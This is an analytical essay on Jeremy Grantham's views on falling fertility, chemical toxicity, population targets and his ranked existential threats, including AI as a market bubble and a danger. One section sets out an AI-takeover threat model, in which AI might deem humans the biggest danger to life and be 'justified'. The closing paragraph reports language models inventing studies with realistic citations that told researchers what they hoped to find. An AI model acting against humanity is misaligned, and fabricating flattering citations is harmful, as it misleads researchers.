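Demographers distinguish the biological ability to have children from the number people have, and most explain low birth rates mainly by choice. Grantham largely agrees about the past. He told Hagens that toxicity had been "a rounding error" and the decline "overwhelmingly choice". Women want careers, parents now expect to spend far more time on each child, and housing and childcare are expensive. He thought chemicals had begun to have a noticeable effect only in recent years. Four months later he called toxicity "a major and totally unappreciated contributor" to population collapse in the developed world.

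The timing supports what he said to Hagens. He compares men's sperm supply to an overbuilt Victorian bridge and writes that the first 40 or 45 percent of the decline had no apparent effect. But world fertility was already falling from its 1960s peak of 5.3 children per woman, and South Korea's rate dropped below 2.1 in the early 1980s, so by his own account chemicals can't explain those falls.

Grantham replies that choice may itself be partly chemical, since hormones govern desire. In a Japanese survey of 8,000 people aged 20 to 49, about 45 percent had had no sex in the previous year. In the United States, the share of adults having sex weekly fell from 49 percent in 1989 to 35 percent in 2021. Social changes could also explain these figures, since fewer people now live with a partner, and phones and online entertainment take up time in the evenings. Couples who want two children also don't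 need to have sex every week for decades. Grantham's reply is hard to test because he can count almost any decision against having children as possible evidence of poisoning.

### Does he want fewer people?

In 2019, in Bloomberg Businessweek's *Investing Prophet Jeremy Grantham Takes Aim at Climate Change*, Grantham applauded falling fertility in rich countries and said people had finally discovered that children are "both expensive and incredibly inconvenient". He showed audiences a chart of world population and told them that if it were a stock, they should "panic and go short". He doubted that farmers could feed the 11.2 billion people then forecast for 2100.

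In late 2024 Grantham told Hagens that a fertility rate of 2.1 babies per woman was part of the commons, like clean water and soil, and that he wouldn't have said so ten years earlier. The headline of Lichtenberg's 2026 article lists shrinking populations as part of a "deeper crisis", which could lead a reader to conclude that Grantham had reversed his position on population.

In the Morningstar transcript from the same year, Grantham said that climate change, scarce resources and toxins would probably end civilization. The "one escape clause", he said, was for population to fall to perhaps 2 billion, or even 1 billion, over six generations, with plenty of cheap green energy. He feared it would fall so fast that science and society would disappear. "I want the population to go down, but I don't want it to collapse," he said.

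So the goal is the same as in 2019, and the new worry is speed. This is a consistent position, though his paper can obscure it: the 2 or 3 billion people that he forecasts there for 2200, amid warnings of collapse, is the number he told Hagens the world needs to reach. His fear makes most sense for individual countries. To go from about 8 billion people to 2 billion in six generations, each generation would have to be about 0.79 times the size of the last, which implies a fertility rate of roughly:

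2.1 × (2/8)^(1/6) ≈ 1.7

That is close to the American rate of 1.65 on Grantham's own chart, and far above South Korea's. The world rate is still about 2.3. His way out therefore requires most countries to settle near the American level for almost two centuries and then return to 2.1, although by his own account governments have hardly ever managed to change birth rates.

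## Where does AI stand among the threats he lists?

Grantham has called AI extremely risky, but he has not ranked it equal to climate change. None of his main lists of threats from 2023 to 2025 includes AI. In 2026 he began to mention it alongside the other threats, but only in passing.

### The lists compared

Grantham's most formal list of threats is in a footnote to the March 2025 paper on toxicity. He names five challenges that he considers certain to become existential or near-existential threats unless people deal with them within a few decades: climate change, resource depletion, biodiversity collapse, deficiencies of capitalism, and toxicity.

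His evidence of biodiversity collapse mainly concerns small animals. He writes that the total weight of the world's insects is falling by about 2 percent a year, which would halve it in 35 years. American amphibians are declining by 3.8 percent a year, which would leave about one in fifty after a century. Insects pollinate crops, break down dung and feed birds, so he fears that many other species would decline with them. He also lists the deficiencies of capitalism, meaning incentives that let a company keep its profits while the public bears the harm from pollution, soil erosion and climate damage.

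Population decline is not one of the five either, although much of the paper is about it. Grantham sees it partly as a result of toxicity and partly as a way out of the other problems. He can therefore be very worried about a danger that this footnote leaves out.

His other lists vary with the occasion. In *The Great Paradox of the U.S. Market!* (Grantham, 2024), he warned investors about climate damage, scarce resources, toxicity and aging workforces, and discussed AI only as a new technology that had set off a bubble. In a companion paper the same month, *Sustainability or Bust* (Grantham, 2024), he added agriculture to the list. The description of *Jeremy Grantham Part II* (2025), a Master Investor Podcast episode on the biggest risks to markets and humanity, mentions three threats, none of them AI. AI first appears near the other threats in *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), a two-part paper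 with Edward Chancellor.

| Date | Source | Threats named | Is AI among them? | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | The Great Simplification | Conflict with Russia and China, shrinking trade, falling births, scarce resources | No | "a very dangerous set" |
| Mar 2024 | Grantham, on the US market | Climate, resources, toxicity, falling births and aging | No | "long-term negatives" |
| Mar 2024 | Grantham, on growth | Toxicity and population, resources, climate, agriculture | No, but he planned a later paper on its "new risks" | "existential" or "nearly so" |
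| Mar 2025 | Grantham, on toxicity | The five challenges | No | "guaranteed to be existential (or nearly so)" |
| July 2025 | The Master Investor Podcast | Toxicity, declining fertility, climate | No | "biggest long term risks" (the show's words) |
| Jan 2026 | Grantham, on AI | Climate, toxicity | Discussed beside them | "unpleasant but powerful developments" |
| Apr 2026 | Lichtenberg | Population, resources, toxicity | No | "the viability of the species is at risk" |
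| May 2026 | Excess Returns | Chemicals, fertility, climate | Added at the end | "Even worrying about AI" |
| June 2026 | Morningstar | Finite resources, climate, toxins | Yes, once | "including, as it turns out, AI" |

Grantham comes closest to ranking the threats in his Morningstar interview. He complained that companies keep selling products they know are dangerous, such as asbestos and leaded gasoline. He said people therefore neglect the long-term factors in their own survival, "including, as it turns out, AI". But later in the interview, when he said the doomers were right and humanity was "going out of business", he named only climate change, resources and toxins. He told Excess Returns that chemicals, fertility and climate were reasons for young people to choose useful careers. He then said there were plenty of other serious topics, and that even AI would be worth worrying about.

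Grantham does not rank AI against the other threats in any of the sources in the table, though he has ranked other threats. In late 2024 he said on The Great Simplification that toxicity was "more dangerous, traveling faster" than climate change.

His 2026 memoir is poor evidence of where he ranks AI. He told Morningstar that Chancellor chose what went into it and that he himself could only take things out. Chancellor kept the discussion of long-term threats short because financial readers dislike the topic. The subjects Grantham pushed to expand were falling population and infertility.

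Grantham's giving is mainly environmental. According to Morningstar's biographical note, he and his family started the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment in 1997, and it supports research and action on climate change. Lichtenberg writes that Grantham has also long funded research into male fertility. Neither source mentions a grant for AI safety. That is weak evidence of how he ranks AI today, because AI safety, unlike research on chemical pollution, doesn't fit an environmental foundation.

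### Why might he leave AI out?

Grantham doesn't explain in the 2024 and 2025 papers why he leaves AI off his list, so any explanation is an inference. The word "guaranteed" in his footnote suggests that he was listing only dangers he considers certain to be ruinous if people ignore them. AI would not qualify, however bad the worst case is, because he thinks nobody knows how it will turn out.

Whether a harm is guaranteed is a poor test for deciding what to worry about, though. Suppose pollution were certain to kill 1 percent of humanity, and AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Only pollution would be a guaranteed harm, but AI's expected death toll would be ten times as high.

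He may also think that AI already gets enough attention. He describes his job as studying "underrated long-term problems", and he told Hagens that almost nobody recognized toxicity. AI is much more widely recognized, and Chancellor writes in *Valuing AI* that about a hundred new academic papers on it appear every day.

Grantham also likes long numerical records, such as commodity prices since 1900 or sperm counts since 1973. His closing advice to Morningstar's listeners was "Look at the data." No such record exists for machines more intelligent than people. He said in 2023 that AI was not his specialty, but that probably matters less than the lack of data, because he isn't a specialist in reproductive medicine either and he wrote a long paper about it.

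### How can AI be a bubble, a great invention and a danger?

In *Valuing AI*, Grantham says that AI shares are in a bubble, that AI may be an invention on the scale of the nineteenth-century railways, and that it could turn out very badly for people. These claims are compatible, because a share can cost far too much even if the technology behind it changes the world.

In Grantham's account, AI causes a bubble because it is such a great invention. Anyone can see that a computer that talks fluently is important, so everybody wants to invest. Companies then build more than they can profitably use, and prices collapse before the technology matures.

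Chancellor writes in his half of the paper that investment in railways reached about 7 percent of national income at the peak of the British mania in the 1840s. Parliament had authorized 8,000 miles of new line. Revenue and passenger traffic would have had to grow at least fivefold in five years for these lines to earn the expected 10 percent. Companies built three separate lines between London and Peterborough. Railway shares lost more than 65 percent of their value, but Britain kept its railways.

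Grantham later told Excess Returns that AI investment was unprecedented as a share of GDP, "even including railroads". Chancellor's figures don't support this. He puts capital spending by the largest AI companies at 1.3 percent of US GDP in 2025 and projects 1.6 percent for 2026. Smaller companies would add to that, but they would have to spend more than three times as much as the largest ones to match the British railway peak. GMO is also less certain than Grantham that the spending will end badly. According to Fortune (2026), the firm's February paper *Sink or Swim* examined whether investment booms are wise or overoptimistic but gave no clear answer.

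The railway comparison explains how a good technology can ruin its investors, but it doesn't explain the danger of AI, because railways were never more intelligent than people. Grantham told Lichtenberg, "There are kind of layers of time around reality," and put the stock market in the shortest layer. Lichtenberg's article then turns to population and resources, and Grantham didn't apply the idea to AI, but it fits what he has said elsewhere. Over a few years, the main event is the bubble. Over perhaps a decade, competition turns AI into an ordinary business expense. Over several decades, machines gain powers far beyond those of people. This is how he could say in 2023 that AI's effect on the market was trivial compared with the long-run risk.

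Share prices are a very poor measure of that risk. Chancellor quotes a market joke that you should always sell insurance against asteroids, because if one hits, nobody will be left to collect. Similarly, an investor who expects AI to kill everyone can't profit from being right, so even a well-founded fear of extinction might barely move the price of AI shares.

The bubble could still affect the danger. Chancellor says the big technology companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each fears that a rival will win if it holds back, so together they spend too much. Their shareholders may lose money, but the spending also pays for computers and research, which probably brings very powerful AI sooner. Neither Grantham nor Chancellor makes this connection in the paper.

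### The case for danger in *Valuing AI*

The paper also contains one of Grantham's fullest arguments that AI could turn against people. He recommends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and calls it "chilling and very persuasive". He then compares AI to advanced civilizations, which have crushed less advanced ones throughout history, often casually, and to invasive species, none of which has ever made friendly allowances for the species it found.

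Comparisons to conquerors and invasive species are good reasons not to count on mercy once a conflict has begun, but they are weaker evidence that one would begin. Conquerors wanted land and labor, and evolution shaped invasive species to compete for food and space. An AI system's goals depend on how its developers train it and how well the training works.

Grantham also suggests that a more advanced intelligence might come to value other groups and even other species more, as people have over the past century. His own figures make this less comforting, because people did much of their damage to wild mammals while their concern for animals was growing. In *Sustainability or Bust*, he writes that the total weight of the world's mammals, by which he means wild ones, has fallen by 50 to 70 percent in 60 years. Wild mammals now make up 4 percent of all mammals by weight, and people, livestock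 and pets make up the rest.

He then ties AI to his environmental fears. People have looked after air, water and soil so badly, he writes, that AI systems might conclude that humans are "the biggest danger to life on earth", and they would be "quite justified". This differs from Hinton's worry about a machine that removes people because they get in the way of its task. Grantham's AI would have to care about life on earth for its own sake, and such an AI might clean up the planet without harming people.

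Even here he did not predict disaster. He allowed "a chance" that AI would treat people well, and four months later he called the outcome a guessing game.

### Would AI make his other threats better or worse?

Writers most readily link AI to scarce metals. Lichtenberg writes that the data centers behind the AI boom depend entirely on the metals Grantham is worried about, but he doesn't quote Grantham saying so. The nearest point in *Valuing AI* is Chancellor's statement that AI investment has started to push up the prices of copper, silver and electricity, which he presents as a limit on the boom, not as a threat to civilization. US electricity prices had risen by 39 percent in five years, but almost two of those years came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole cause.

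Grantham himself has said more about workers. In March 2024 he announced a series of six papers and planned to cover AI in the last. He hoped AI would save enough labor to offset some of the pressure from a shrinking workforce. By late 2024 he was telling Hagens that machines don't shop. The toxicity paper of March 2025, which predicts falling workforces, doesn't mention AI.

The forecast of labor shortages ignores AI, which is a bigger gap than AI's absence from the list of five challenges. If machines surpass people within decades, as Grantham predicted in 2023, they could do much of the missing workers' work long before 2100.

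His own arithmetic suggests how much difference AI could make. He told Hagens that the US economy grew by 4.5 percent a year in the 1960s, because productivity was rising by 3 percent and the workforce by 1.5 percent. For the next 20 years he expects productivity to rise by about 1.5 percent and the workforce hardly at all:

1960s: 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 percent
Next 20 years: 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 percent

If AI only returned productivity growth to 3 percent, the economy would grow twice as fast as he expects, even with no extra workers. That would help with pensions, since he says whatever retired people receive must come out of the same year's output. Retired people also spend money, so a government that taxed the machines' output to pay pensions would create some of the customers he thinks capitalism will lack.

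Grantham also thinks, however, that faster growth can harm nature. He told Morningstar that cheap green energy in a crowded world would "hurtle us off the cliff that much faster", because people would be richer and pollute more. He was talking about energy, but by the same reasoning even a benevolent AI that made everyone rich could worsen the damage to nature unless population fell or production became much cleaner.

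AI might help make production cleaner. Grantham writes in *Valuing AI* that it may lead to advances in biotechnology, materials and energy, and his toxicity paper expresses the hope that engineered microbes will one day make substitutes for plastics. But when he and his colleagues used language models to search the scientific literature on toxicity and fertility, the models mixed invented studies in with the real ones. The invented studies had realistic citations and reported the results the group hoped to find.
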